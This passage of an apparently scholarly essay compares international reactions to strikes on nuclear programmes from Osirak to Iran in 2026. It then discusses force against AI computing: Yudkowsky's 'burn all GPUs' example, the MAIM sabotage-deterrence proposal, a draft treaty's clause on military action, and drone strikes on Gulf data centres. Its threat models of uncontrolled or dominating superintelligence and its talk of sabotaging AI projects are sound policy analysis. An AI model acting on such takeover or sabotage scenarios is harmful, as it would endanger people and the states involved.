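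The targets were very different, however. Syria had hidden its reactor and had fewer friends than Iraq had in 1981. Spector and Cohen also suggest that violations by Iraq, Iran and North Korea between the two raids had changed which strikes governments thought legitimate, at least for undeclared sites that looked military. Israel also announced its raid on Iraq but kept its raid on Syria secret.

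Research on secrecy helps explain why hiding the raid mattered. In *Secret Wars* (2018), the political scientist Austin Carson asks why rivals sometimes keep each other's secrets. He uses archives to compare covert interventions from the Spanish Civil War to Iran's arming of militias in Iraq in the 2000s. According to Winter-Levy's 2019 review, *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret*, the CIA reported that as many as 30,000 Russians were involved in the Korean War and that Soviet pilots were flying more than 150 aircraft in daily combat. American officials knew they were fighting the Soviet Union in the air but kept it from the public.

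Carson's explanation is that both governments wanted to keep the war small. If the fighting became public, hawks at home might force leaders to respond, and each side might misjudge how far the other meant to go. Denying an operation can signal restraint even when nobody believes the denial. On this account, it matters whether a government acknowledges an act, even if others already know about it.

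Al-Kibar fits this explanation well, since Israel's silence and his own denial gave Assad a way to avoid retaliating. George W. Bush said in April 2008 that disclosing the reactor earlier would have increased the risk of confrontation or retaliation. Analysts at a private institute in Washington had identified the site from commercial satellite images within two months of the raid, but neither Israel nor Syria changed its public position.

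Carson's cases mostly concern major powers that had an interest in keeping a war limited. They do not show why dozens of governments that were not involved in the dispute also said nothing about al-Kibar. Syria's own denial is a simpler explanation for their silence.

Carson has also worked with Allison Carnegie on when governments expose other countries' nuclear violations. Their paper *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* argues that publicity can damage the rules it is supposed to protect. A government that learns of a violation may feel threatened and seek its own weapons. It may also conclude that violations are common and that it would face few consequences for breaking the rules.

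They test this with a model of three states:

1. State A decides whether to break the rules. An enforcer sees what A has done, but state B does not.
2. If A has broken the rules, the enforcer either publishes the violation or hides it. Hiding it has a small cost, *s*.
3. If the enforcer publishes, A decides whether to give up its program or accept punishment.
4. B then decides whether to break the rules too.

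The enforcer's payoff is Θ(*n*), where *n* is the number of the two states, A and B, that comply. Hiding a violation reduces this payoff by *s*. Suppose that A is in violation and will not back down, and that B would copy the violation if it knew about it. If the enforcer publishes the violation, neither state complies and the payoff is Θ(0). If the enforcer hides it, B complies and the payoff is Θ(1) − *s*. The enforcer therefore hides the violation whenever Θ(1) − Θ(0) is greater than *s*. If publicity would make A give up its program, or if B would comply anyway, the enforcer publishes.

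Carnegie and Carson then compared these predictions with declassified American records on secret nuclear programs after 1967. They found that American leaders hid violations when they thought a program was irreversible and likely to be copied, and otherwise shared what they knew. They left out Syria because the United States knew no more about its program than other states did, and Iran because the case was still open.

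Extending the model's logic to al-Kibar anyway gives the wrong prediction. Once Israel had destroyed the reactor, Syria's violation was no longer irreversible and its neighbours had less reason to copy it, so the model predicts that the United States would publish its intelligence at once, but the United States waited more than seven months. Fear of a wider war explains that delay better than concern for the treaty system, although the negotiations with North Korea gave Washington another reason to wait.

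Governments also hide nuclear intelligence to protect their sources. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue that an international organisation can ease this problem if it can analyse and act on secret material without exposing it. Using data on intelligence disclosures and all known proliferation cases, they found that member states shared more intelligence once the IAEA had become better at protecting it. The need to protect intelligence might explain why Israel did not take the al-Kibar case to the agency, since Spector and Cohen think Israel might have had to compromise its intelligence to do so. It does not explain why other governments excused Israel for avoiding the inspectors.

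Chachko found that no condemnation followed Israel's admission in 2018, but the admission came too late to be a good test of whether acknowledgement triggers condemnation. By then Assad's government had spent years attacking its own civilians, and the Islamic State had for a time controlled the area where the reactor had stood. Even governments that disliked the raid in 2007 had reason in 2018 to be glad that the reactor was gone.

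The strikes of June 2025 help to separate the effect of acknowledging an attack from that of the target's safeguards record. Iran, like Syria, had a poor record, but Israel immediately acknowledged its attack on Iran. Governments had ignored the attack on al-Kibar, but dozens condemned the one on Iran, though without the unanimity of 1981, so a poor record was not enough to silence critics. It seems that an acknowledged strike draws a response whatever the target's record, and that a poor record lets governments that want to avoid condemning the attacker talk about that record instead. This inference rests on one case of each kind, spread over 44 years.

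### Israel and the United States in June 2025

The closest comparison is between the first Israeli strikes on Iran and the American strikes nine days later. The IAEA's finding and Iran's government were the same in both cases, and both attackers bombed Natanz. Iran's safeguards record therefore cannot explain why several governments condemned one attack and expressed only concern about the other. The legal merits cannot explain this either, because the American claim of collective self-defence depended on Israel's own claim of self-defence.

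The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) also noted Saudi Arabia's milder wording about the American strikes. Harm from Iran's retaliation cannot explain this wording, because Iran did not fire at the Al Udeid base in Qatar until the following day. As Xu notes, those missiles were intercepted and hurt nobody.

The American raid was also narrower and shorter than Israel's campaign, so a government could sincerely consider it less objectionable. It came nine days into the war, which made it less of a shock, and some governments may by then have put ending the war ahead of assigning blame. But these differences should have influenced all governments in roughly the same way, yet Oman and Iraq condemned the American strikes while other Arab governments responded more mildly than they had to Israel's.

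The attacker's identity is therefore the most likely explanation for the milder statements, as the Gulf states and Japan depended on the United States for protection. But such dependence did not always lead to a mild statement. Iraq, which also hosted American troops, condemned the bombing. Besides American pressure, its government had to consider a powerful neighbour and the Iraqi parties and militias close to that neighbour.

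Research on voting at the United Nations helps define what kind of alignment matters. *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data* (Michael Bailey, Anton Strezhnev and Erik Voeten, 2017) places each government on a scale every year according to its votes in the General Assembly. It uses resolutions repeated in the same words each year to distinguish changes in a government's policy from changes in the agenda. Such a scale would place Britain, Japan and Australia near the United States, which fits their mild reactions to the American bombing.

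General voting alignment does not explain the Gulf monarchies' reactions. They usually disagree with the United States on contested votes in the UN General Assembly, but their reactions became milder when it attacked. Dependence on the attacker for security fits their behaviour better than shared political views. Voting alignment is also a slightly circular explanation, because many contested votes concern Israel and the Middle East, and a government's position on them may reflect the same attitudes that shape its reaction to an Israeli strike.

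### June 2025 and February 2026

Governments do not seem to have responded mainly to the legality or scale of the attacks. The February 2026 attack was much larger than the June 2025 strikes and had a weaker legal justification. Criticism grew in Spain and Italy, but Canada and Australia endorsed the American aim within hours, and the Gulf monarchies, which had condemned Israel in 2025, blamed Iran.

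Both attacks interrupted negotiations, so respect for diplomacy does not explain why the reaction changed. According to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, Oman's foreign minister announced only hours before the 2026 attack that a breakthrough was near. The centre said that few Security Council members condemned the attackers the way they condemned Iran's retaliation, and called this a double standard.

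Iran's attacks on its neighbours, which went far beyond the single missile salvo of June 2025, best explain the Gulf governments' change of position. The Arab League called the attacks "a blatant violation of the sovereignty" of peaceful countries, according to PBS's *World reacts as U.S.-Israeli attacks on Iran sprawl into regional war*. Syria condemned only Iran, which PBS attributes partly to the new government's wish for better relations with Washington and the richer Arab states. A government could now please Washington by denouncing Iran, without having to defend the original attack.

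But the African Union and António Guterres condemned both sides, so harm to the Gulf states did not rule out criticizing the first attack. That harm also does not explain the Canadian and Australian statements, which were about stopping Iran from getting a nuclear weapon.

Iran's killing of protesters in January 2026 also gave governments a reason to care less about Iran than they had in June, and the American raid on Venezuela the same month gave them a reason to worry more about offending Washington. Both events happened within weeks of the war, so their timing alone cannot show which mattered more.

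### Why American allies held back

Rebecca Hamilton, a law professor, argued in Just Security on the first day of the war that allies were protecting themselves. Donald Trump had threatened or used tariffs, territorial seizure, invasion and the abduction of a leader against those who opposed him, so she found it unsurprising that Canada's leaders would "pull their punches". European governments also needed American protection against Russia. She noted that Britain, France, Germany, Australia and Canada had voted that same week for a General Assembly resolution supporting Ukraine against Russia, which had broken the same rule they would not apply to the United States.

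Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen, also writing in Just Security, accepted that reluctance to upset Trump might be part of the explanation, but thought that many governments really did want Iran's nuclear and missile programs stopped. In their view, many no longer saw Iran's government as legitimate after the killings of January. They quoted Roberta Metsola, the president of the European Parliament, who said that international law "cannot be used to defend or justify a bloody dictatorship".

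The two explanations are closer than their tone suggests. In their reply to Shany and Cohen, Dannenbaum and Hamilton describe the allies as either too weak to stand up to Trump or "too enamored" of the outcome they hoped for. The two pairs disagree mainly about what the mild reactions mean for the law. Shany and Cohen see signs of lost faith in the rules, while Dannenbaum and Hamilton see allies letting a few powerful states exempt themselves.

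Friedrich Merz gave some support to both explanations of the allies' motives, fear and agreement, when he said, "Despite our reservations, we share many of their goals". His remark does not show whether Germany would have voiced those reservations more fully if it had been less dependent on the United States.

If a government held back because it wanted Iran's nuclear program stopped, it should have reacted as mildly to Israel's attack in June 2025 as to the American one that followed. Germany reacted mildly to both, and Merz had approved of Israel's attack before the United States joined in. Japan criticised Israel but not the United States, on which it depended more for its defence. This comparison suggests that Germany held back because it shared the attackers' aims, and that Japan did so because it depended on the United States.

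The United States also raided Venezuela, which had no nuclear program, and captured Nicolás Maduro. Bloomberg Government found that Japan, South Korea, Australia and Thailand avoided condemning the raid. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *China, U.S. Allies in Asia Respond to Maduro Capture* says American allies probably feared retaliatory tariffs "or worse". This supports Hamilton, but not decisively, because many Western governments also considered Maduro illegitimate and may have welcomed his removal.

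Greenland is a better test of whether fear keeps allies quiet, because they clearly opposed what the United States wanted. European governments openly rejected Trump's demands for an ally's territory, even though he had threatened Denmark with tariffs. This suggests that their restraint in 2026 came partly from indifference to Iran's fate or sympathy with the attackers' aims.

If fear of American punishment decided how governments reacted, those with the most to lose should have been the most careful. Canada, which sends most of its exports to the United States, supported the attack. Spain had some protection because the European Union conducts trade policy for all its members. Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, said that the attack contributed to "a more uncertain and hostile international order" (WBHM, *Here’s how world leaders are reacting to the US-Israel strikes on Iran*, 2026).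 Spain also refused to let American forces use joint bases for the war, and Trump threatened to block trade (Ali, *Silence of the lambs*, 2026).

Trump's threat shows that governments had good reason to fear him, but he made it after Spain had acted, so it doesn't prove that fear had silenced the others. Fear alone also doesn't explain Canada's statement, since Canada could have stayed out of trouble as Britain did, by saying very little. The Canadian government may have hoped for better treatment on trade, or it may have meant what it said. Ukraine's motives are even harder to determine, because it needed American weapons but also had its own reason to oppose Iran, as Russia had been attacking Ukrainian cities with Iranian-designed drones.

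Studies of aid make American pressure a more plausible explanation. In *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker (2006) found that American aid to a country was on average 59 per cent higher in years when it held a temporary Council seat than in other years. A government that spends money to influence Council members might well punish them too, although the study does not show which votes the aid changed.

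Office clearly gives politicians reasons for caution that they lack in opposition. In 2003, Anthony Albanese, then in opposition, warned that supporting unilateral American pre-emptive strikes would change "forever the way that international politics works". As prime minister in June 2025, he backed the strikes on Iran. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Preemptive and Preventive Wars*, which recalls the earlier speech, attributes the change to Australia's dependence on the American alliance and mentions the argument that he was protecting the AUKUS submarine partnership. His foreign minister, Penny Wong, pointed to Iran's non-compliance when asked whether the strikes were legal. Albanese could also argue that the cases differ, because Iran did have enriched uranium, while the weapons attributed to Iraq in 2003 did not exist.

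Cabinet papers and diplomatic cables would be the strongest evidence. Hamilton would be largely right if officials advised that the attack was unlawful and ministers then discussed tariffs or troops, while Shany and Cohen would be largely right if ministers discussed how much safer the region would be without an Iranian bomb. Most such papers will stay closed for decades. The allies' selective use of the law is weaker evidence than critics think. Modern Diplomacy's *When Silence Speaks Volumes*, a freelance commentary, complains that the European Union condemned Russian attacks on Ukrainian nuclear plants in 2022 but not the 2025 strikes on Iran. Both explanations predict that contrast, because European governments neither depended on Russia for protection nor shared its aims.

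Public opinion may also have made it easier for allied leaders to excuse a strike. In *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*, Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks (2013) asked samples of Britons and Americans whether they would support bombing the nuclear sites of a hypothetical country that was about to build its first nuclear weapon. They randomly varied the country's description. Support was more than ten percentage points lower in both samples when the country was a democracy. Respondents felt less threatened by a democracy and had stronger moral objections to attacking it.

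The experiment measured support for a strike by the respondents' own country, so it only suggests how they might judge one by an ally. It also better explains why such strikes get any support than why reactions to them differ. Iraq, Syria and Iran were all under authoritarian rule at the time of the strikes, so this cannot explain why governments condemned one raid and ignored another.

### How much nine strikes can show

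Dependence on the attacker is the best-supported explanation, because the comparison within June 2025 holds the most other factors constant. It also fits the reactions to Israel's strike in 1981. Britain and Japan could condemn Israel that June without offending the United States, which was condemning Israel too. When the United States opposed the General Assembly's resolution in November, 34 governments abstained. Some may have abstained because the November text was harsher, but the pattern is what dependence would predict.

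There is fairly good evidence that acknowledging a strike affects the reaction to it. In the table, prompt collective condemnation of a named attacker came only after acknowledged strikes. But the acknowledged strikes of 1993 and 1998 did not draw such condemnation. In those cases the attackers held vetoes and could claim to be enforcing the Security Council's demands. Attackers also do not choose secrecy at random. Israel hid its raid on Syria, which it expected to cooperate in the denial, so Syria's willingness to stay quiet may have mattered as much as Israel's silence.

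The target's safeguards record probably affects how united the critics are. Iraq's good record in 1981 made it easier for governments with little else in common to vote together, while Iran's poor record in 2025 gave governments that were reluctant to condemn the strikes an excuse not to. A good record is not enough to secure a condemnation, since the first raid on Osirak drew none. Harm the target does to third states has a clearer effect, at least on the reactions of those states, but almost all the evidence comes from one war. Strikes made during an existing war probably also draw less condemnation, though much of the evidence for this comes from Iran and Iraq in the 1980s.

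Legal merit explains little of the variation between cases. It may still matter to particular governments, and it seems to have mattered to Sierra Leone, which applied much the same test of imminence in 1981 and 2025. A legal rule against such strikes was in force throughout, so these cases do not show whether governments would have reacted the same way without it.

The table does not allow precise estimates of how much each factor matters. It has six explanatory columns, running from the veto to third-state harm and including the attacker's identity. Even if each had only two possible values, there would be 64 possible combinations, but the table has only nine rows, and several share the same combination. The strikes also influenced one another. Israel planned the 2007 raid after seeing the reaction to the 1981 strike, and governments responding to the 2026 war had already set out similar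 positions the previous June.

Counting individual governments instead of strikes would produce hundreds of observations, but many would come from joint statements and so would not be independent. The sample includes only strikes that governments carried out, all on targets in the Middle East. The most useful missing case would be a peacetime attack on an inspected program, openly acknowledged by an attacker with no Security Council veto and no powerful protector. A mild reaction to such an attack would be hard to explain by fear of the attacker or by the target's safeguards record.

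## AI computing as a target, and the Gulf data-centre attacks of 2026

A few writers on artificial intelligence think governments may one day threaten or use force against the computing that AI depends on. Their main fear is superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly every mental task. Its makers might lose control of it and everyone might die, or they might keep control and use it to dominate every other country.

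Using force against AI development is conceivable because it depends on hardware. Anyone can copy software in seconds, but companies train the most advanced AI on thousands of expensive, specialised chips in large buildings that governments can find, inspect or destroy. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares the chips to uranium, the scarce material that let governments control who could build a nuclear weapon.

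These writers also have a version of the "last chance" argument that Israel made in 1981 and 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continues, a dangerous project will eventually fit on hardware too small and common to monitor. A government that believes this has a reason to act early, before it can prove that anyone is in danger.

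### Yudkowsky's two statements

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has written about destroying AI chips in two well-known texts. One contains a thought experiment and the other a policy proposal, but readers often confuse them.

The thought experiment comes from Yudkowsky's 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI as capable as a person in all areas. Yudkowsky argued that two years after one group could build an AI able to destroy the world, about five others could too, so the leaders would only delay the disaster by holding back. He concluded that the first group to build an AI it could control would have to use it for a "pivotal act", an action powerful enough to stop everyone else from building an uncontrolled one.

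His usual example of such an act was "burn all GPUs", the graphics processing units on which most AI runs, though he immediately added that he did not advocate it. He called the example a "mild overestimate" of the power required, and used it to test whether proposals for making AI safe could control an AI strong enough to do that. He said he had picked an example he could disown because every real candidate was too far outside acceptable opinion to discuss.

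In that passage an AI's builders act, rather than a government. Yudkowsky does not consider how governments would respond, although burning all GPUs would be an attack on every country that has any. Hendrycks and colleagues, citing another of his discussions from 2022, group the idea with "aggressive calls" for unilateral action. This is unfair to the example, which he disowned, but fairer to his reasoning, because he did think somebody would have to do something roughly that powerful.

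In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published in TIME in 2023, Yudkowsky called for a worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries, and for tracking every GPU sold. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of chips, he wrote, its members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." Governments would carry out these strikes under an agreement they had negotiated, against one facility at a time.

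*Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* gave more attention to foreign reactions. It called for diplomats to say openly that preventing extinction by AI ranked above preventing a full nuclear exchange. It also said allied nuclear states should be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk from large training runs.

After an outcry, Yudkowsky said he had not meant using nuclear weapons first, or using them on data centres at all. In his example, Russia builds a banned cluster and threatens nuclear retaliation for any conventional attack, believing the allies will back down. If the allies would bomb the cluster anyway, Russia's mistake could start a nuclear war, so he argued that the allies should make their resolve clear beforehand.

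Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that Yudkowsky was asking readers to fear a hypothetical danger more than the nuclear war his own policy would probably cause. The headline overstates Yudkowsky's article, which accepts a risk of nuclear war but does not recommend one. But the objection correctly identifies that the disagreement depends on how likely the danger is. Yudkowsky considered it very likely that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, and on that assumption almost any other risk is worth taking to prevent it. A government that thought the danger remote would see his policy only as a threat to bomb another country's computers.

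Other critics objected that Yudkowsky wanted to enforce the treaty against states that had refused to join it. A reader commenting on a copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* knew of no treaty that authorises force against a non-member unless the non-member attacks first. Somebody had offered Osirak as a counterexample, and the reader answered that Israel's raid was unlawful, though he thought Israel had been right to carry it out. He was correct about the law as the Security Council stated it in 1981. The only answer in the article is that "we all live or die as one", so states should not treat the matter as a conflict between nations. This argument works only if the country being bombed and other states share Yudkowsky's view of the danger.

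### Sabotage as deterrence

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes force between rivals without any treaty. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then the head of the AI company Scale AI. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the "mutual assured destruction" that kept nuclear powers from attacking each other in the Cold War. Their argument has four steps:

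1. A state races to build superintelligence ahead of everyone else.
2. Its rivals lose whatever happens, because the state will either lose control of the AI or use it to dominate them.
3. The rivals therefore disable the project before it succeeds, by secret sabotage if they can, by open cyberattack if they must, and by bombing only as a last resort.
4. Every state can foresee this, so none of them races.

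Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this position. They deny advocating attacks and say they are analysing a situation, as Cold War strategists analysed nuclear deterrence. The denial is only partly convincing, since they also recommend that states improve their ability to sabotage AI projects. They call the attacks "preventive", which is accurate because a rival's training run is not an armed attack or the start of one.

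They examine how rivals would behave in detail but say little about how everyone else would. Their chapter on deterrence mentions the diplomatic consequences of an attack only once, saying that some cyberattacks would leave few visible traces and cause "minimal diplomatic fallout." The aftermath of al-Kibar gives this some support, since other governments said very little about a strike that neither side would describe. The chapter gives no similar estimate for bombing, which they consider probably unnecessary.

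"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes ways to keep any attack from becoming a wider war. States would tell each other in advance how they might escalate, and would build large data centres far from cities. Inspectors would distinguish projects aimed at superintelligence from computers that run consumer services. Rivals would also agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972 so that each stayed vulnerable to the other.

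Critics have asked whether that vulnerability would last. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says such a standoff may arise by default, but would be stable only if each side can see what the other is building and can disrupt it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more pessimistic. It says a well-funded, government-backed project might learn to resist spies and hackers. Deterrence would then rest entirely on the threat of missiles, "resulting in a dangerously unstable situation."

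*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* answers that governments can deliberately increase visibility and the capacity for sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues add that burying a huge data centre to shield it from missiles would add years to its construction and raise its total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars, and that insiders and hackers could still sabotage it. These replies weaken the objection but don't remove it. A state that felt threatened enough might still pay for a buried site. The longer construction time would give its rivals years to decide whether to bomb it.

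### The draft treaty's terms on force

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at MIRI published a full draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt work on superintelligence, possibly for decades. The draft forbids training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP) and requires approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, would have exceeded the limit, since its training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

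Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors would have to be kept in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would cover groups of chips far smaller than those in giant data centres. The authors compare their inspections to the IAEA's safeguards, because a country could keep using its chips as long as inspectors could check what it used them for.

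Article XII of the draft covers "protective actions", which include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes. Its main terms are these:

| Subject | What the draft provides |
|---|---|
| Grounds for acting | Credible evidence that any state or other actor, inside the treaty or outside it, is working on superintelligence in breach of its rules or is about to |
| Steps to take first | Except in emergencies, measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council |
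| Limits on force | The action must be necessary and proportionate, and must not serve to annex territory or change a government |
| Publicity | The attacker states its purpose, what it targeted and when it will stop, as soon as security permits |
| Reactions of other members | They do not regard a measured action as a provocation, and do not answer it with reprisals or sanctions |
| Review | An executive council examines every action and can call for sanctions if it was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly aimed |

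The clause on other members' reactions sets this plan apart from the others, because governments would settle their response before any strike instead of improvising it afterwards, as they did over Osirak and Iran. A member that thought another had misused Article XII could still raise a formal dispute. But the United States and China would be the first members of the council that reviews each action, so either would help to judge its own strikes.

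The draft would apply Article XII even to states that had never joined the treaty, and to any state that had withdrawn. Such a state could still invoke the UN Charter, which prevails over other treaties when they conflict. But the Security Council would be unlikely to decide in its favour, because the treaty's two leading members both hold vetoes.

The draft relies on self-defence under Article 51. Its authors say self-defence "may require pre-emptive actions" because the threat from superintelligence would be so large and would develop so fast. The UN's high-level panel considered a similar argument for nuclear weapons in 2004 and rejected it because any state could then claim the same right. The argument is somewhat stronger for AI if superintelligence really would kill people everywhere, since every state could then claim to be a victim. But it also requires a government to know that a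 project is near success, and the draft's authors say that nobody can reliably predict when an AI system will become dangerous.

The precedents cited are sanctions on Iran, the Stuxnet computer attack on Iranian centrifuges, the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the strikes on Iran in June 2025. These show that states use force against technology they fear, but not that other states accept it. Russia and China rejected the legal case for the 1998 bombing, and dozens of governments condemned Israel's strikes in 2025.

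The authors expect leaders to support limited force once they understand the danger, but concede that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt. They say similar agreements often leave the threat of force unstated, but they spelled it out because they thought a clear threat would deter better and written limits would make abuse harder.

### Where the computing is

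American companies own most of the world's AI computing. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it could identify, and China about 15 per cent. Companies owned about 80 per cent of the total identified, and governments and universities owned most of the rest. These figures are rough, because the survey covered a small part of the world's AI computing and came before the largest recent building projects.

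The United States and China also do most frontier AI development. In late 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries stopped, the next competitor would need perhaps a couple of years.

Chip manufacturing is more concentrated than chip ownership. The American company Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them. Hendrycks and colleagues call dependence on Taiwan "a critical vulnerability" and warn that a blockade or an invasion could end the West's lead in AI. A war over the island could cut off chip supplies to nearly every country, even if nobody meant to attack AI.

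Many governments rent computing from foreign companies instead of owning it. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing arm, supplies government departments, universities and businesses from data centres in 39 regions, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters*. Three are in the Middle East: the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Israel. Some customers use a region in their own country, so an American company holds a government's data on that government's soil.

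The Gulf states had been trying to become a major centre for AI computing. Semafor's *Gulf AI infrastructure faces its first stress test* (2026) reported that Microsoft was putting $15 billion into the UAE and that Nvidia had sought licences to ship advanced chips there and to Saudi Arabia. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, was leading construction of a UAE-US AI campus designed to draw five gigawatts of power, about as much as five large nuclear reactors produce. G42 was also building data centres in Africa, Asia, Europe and the United States.

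These arrangements spread the harm from a strike well beyond the country where the building stands. The building may belong to a company from one state, the chips may come from another, and the data may belong to customers in several more. A half-built reactor like Osirak involved far fewer outsiders, though France had supplied it and the strike killed a French technician.

### The drone strikes of 1 March 2026

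Early on 1 March, the day after the United States and Israel opened their war on Iran, drones hit two AWS data centres in the UAE. Another came down near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. Amazon at first said only that "objects" had struck its building in the UAE and caused a fire, then confirmed the drone strikes on 2 March. Amazon, quoted by AP, said the strikes caused structural damage and cut power, and that water used to put out fires caused further damage in some places.

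Iran probably aimed at Amazon, although this was unclear at first. Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026) assumed that the drones were part of Iran's retaliation but left open whether it had chosen the data centres deliberately. Direct hits on two of the company's buildings are unlikely to have been chance, and Iran's later conduct removed most of the doubt. In late March its Revolutionary Guards published a list of 18 companies they might attack, including American technology firms and G42. In April a second AWS site in Bahrain was damaged.

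The disruption at first seemed modest. The strikes mainly affected customers in the region, whereas software faults at AWS have interrupted services around the world. Amazon urged those customers to move their work to data centres elsewhere, and said within days that repairs in the UAE were progressing.

Repairs took far longer than that suggested. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported in mid-September that the damaged sites were still offline. Amazon acknowledged the same month that it could not restore its services in Bahrain or in parts of the UAE. It was replacing the equipment in the UAE and promised an update in the coming months. For Bahrain, it said it had tried every way to recover the data that customers had not moved in time, and would give another update in early 2027, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western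 firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, reports permanent losses in the UAE as well.

These attacks are the nearest real case to the strikes that Yudkowsky, Hendrycks and MIRI discuss, but the AWS sites were general-purpose data centres. The ones in Bahrain served businesses, banks and government agencies, with AI as one service among several, and there is no sign that anyone was training a frontier model there. Iran did not say that it was trying to stop a dangerous AI project.

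### Iran's reasons and the claim of 21 July

Iran accused technology companies of helping its enemies fight. In October the speaker of its parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, announced a "Persian Gulf Data Authority" to punish anyone in the region who supported such companies. EnterpriseAM quotes him warning governments, funds and firms not to give any support, including finance, equity, land and energy, to any AI or data company "aiding invasions or killing children". The threat therefore covered governments that only rent out a site or supply it with electricity.

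The law of war gives this complaint some basis. A data centre is normally a civilian object, but it can become a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it brings a definite military advantage. Amazon sells cloud services to the US Defense Department, but to justify the strikes under this rule, Iran would have had to show that these particular buildings were helping American or Israeli forces. A general accusation against the company is not enough.

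The Revolutionary Guards gave a different reason for an attack they claimed on 21 July. They said they had fired several cruise missiles at Amazon's "central data infrastructure" in Bahrain and destroyed it. Al Bawaba's *Iran claims destroying Amazon facility in Bahrain* (2026) reports that they described this as a response to Darkhovin, the unfinished nuclear plant that Iran had accused the United States of hitting two days earlier. *IRGC Attacks Amazon Data Center in Bahrain in Response to US Strikes* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, repeats the claim and the link to the nuclear site.

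Neither report includes confirmation from Amazon or Bahrain. EnterpriseAM's summary of the damage three months later lists the March and April strikes and Amazon's September update, but no July strike. The claim may still be true. Amazon's services in Bahrain were probably already down, so customers would have noticed little difference after another hit. But the Guards had an obvious reason to exaggerate, since they wanted to show that Iran could answer an attack on its nuclear program.

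Their justification is weak even if the strike on Darkhovin took place as they described it. They called Darkhovin a civilian facility, so by their own account they answered an attack on one civilian site by attacking another. The site they attacked was in Bahrain, which had not bombed Darkhovin. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions forbids reprisals against civilian objects. Iran has not ratified it, but when Iran complained about Darkhovin, it relied on the principle that civilian sites must not be attacked.

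### What governments and companies did about it

No government appears to have condemned the attacks on data centres as a distinct kind of wrong. When the Security Council condemned Iran's attacks on its neighbours in resolution 2817, ten days after the first strikes on Amazon, it singled out residential areas and "civilian objects". That phrase covers a commercial data centre unless it was serving a military purpose. The United Nations account of the text and debate does not mention data centres, cloud computing or AI. Bahrain's representative came closest, calling the Gulf a pillar of global security, trade and economic stability.

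Bahrain had another opportunity to raise the damage to Amazon in July, when its foreign minister described the war's effects to the Council, but the example in the UN's summary is the drone strike on an ammonia tank. The Council also made no decision in response to the Guards' claim of 21 July, and reports of the claim quote no government's reaction.

The simplest explanation for the muted reaction is that governments had more serious attacks to protest. Iran was firing hundreds of drones and missiles at Gulf countries and hitting homes and ports, and nobody reported deaths at the data centres. No organisation had a duty to respond, either. When Israel bombed Osirak, the IAEA could say that the raid had damaged its inspection system, and its members could condemn the raid through the agency's board. Data centres have no international inspectors, and no body of resolutions covers armed attacks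 on them.

Gulf governments may have said little for commercial reasons, although none has admitted this. They were promoting their countries to foreign investors as safe places for computing, and a campaign at the United Nations about the attacks on data centres would have drawn attention to the danger.

Work on more than $100 billion of large AI projects in the Gulf continued without a broad stoppage, despite a sharp rise in insurance costs and delays that some consultants blamed on the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. Tahir Gok, a consultant on data centres in the region, would have ranked the Middle East ahead of Europe for growth at the start of the year, but in October he told EnterpriseAM, "we need to wait and see." Two Egyptian firms had meanwhile committed $400 million to compete for the business.

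Companies and governments also looked for ways to make their computing harder to disable. One consultant told Semafor that contracts should allow critical AI systems to move to allied countries within minutes of a disruption. Saudi Arabia and the UAE were already exploring "digital embassies", in which one state keeps its data in another's territory but under its own law. The UAE was considering whether to split its five-gigawatt campus into a network of sites across the country.

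Dispersing data centres makes sense for a country within range of Iranian drones. But if the leading AI powers did the same, they would weaken the mutual vulnerability on which Hendrycks and colleagues rely, and an attacker that still wanted to stop a project would have to hit many more places.

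## How other states would react to a strike on AI computing

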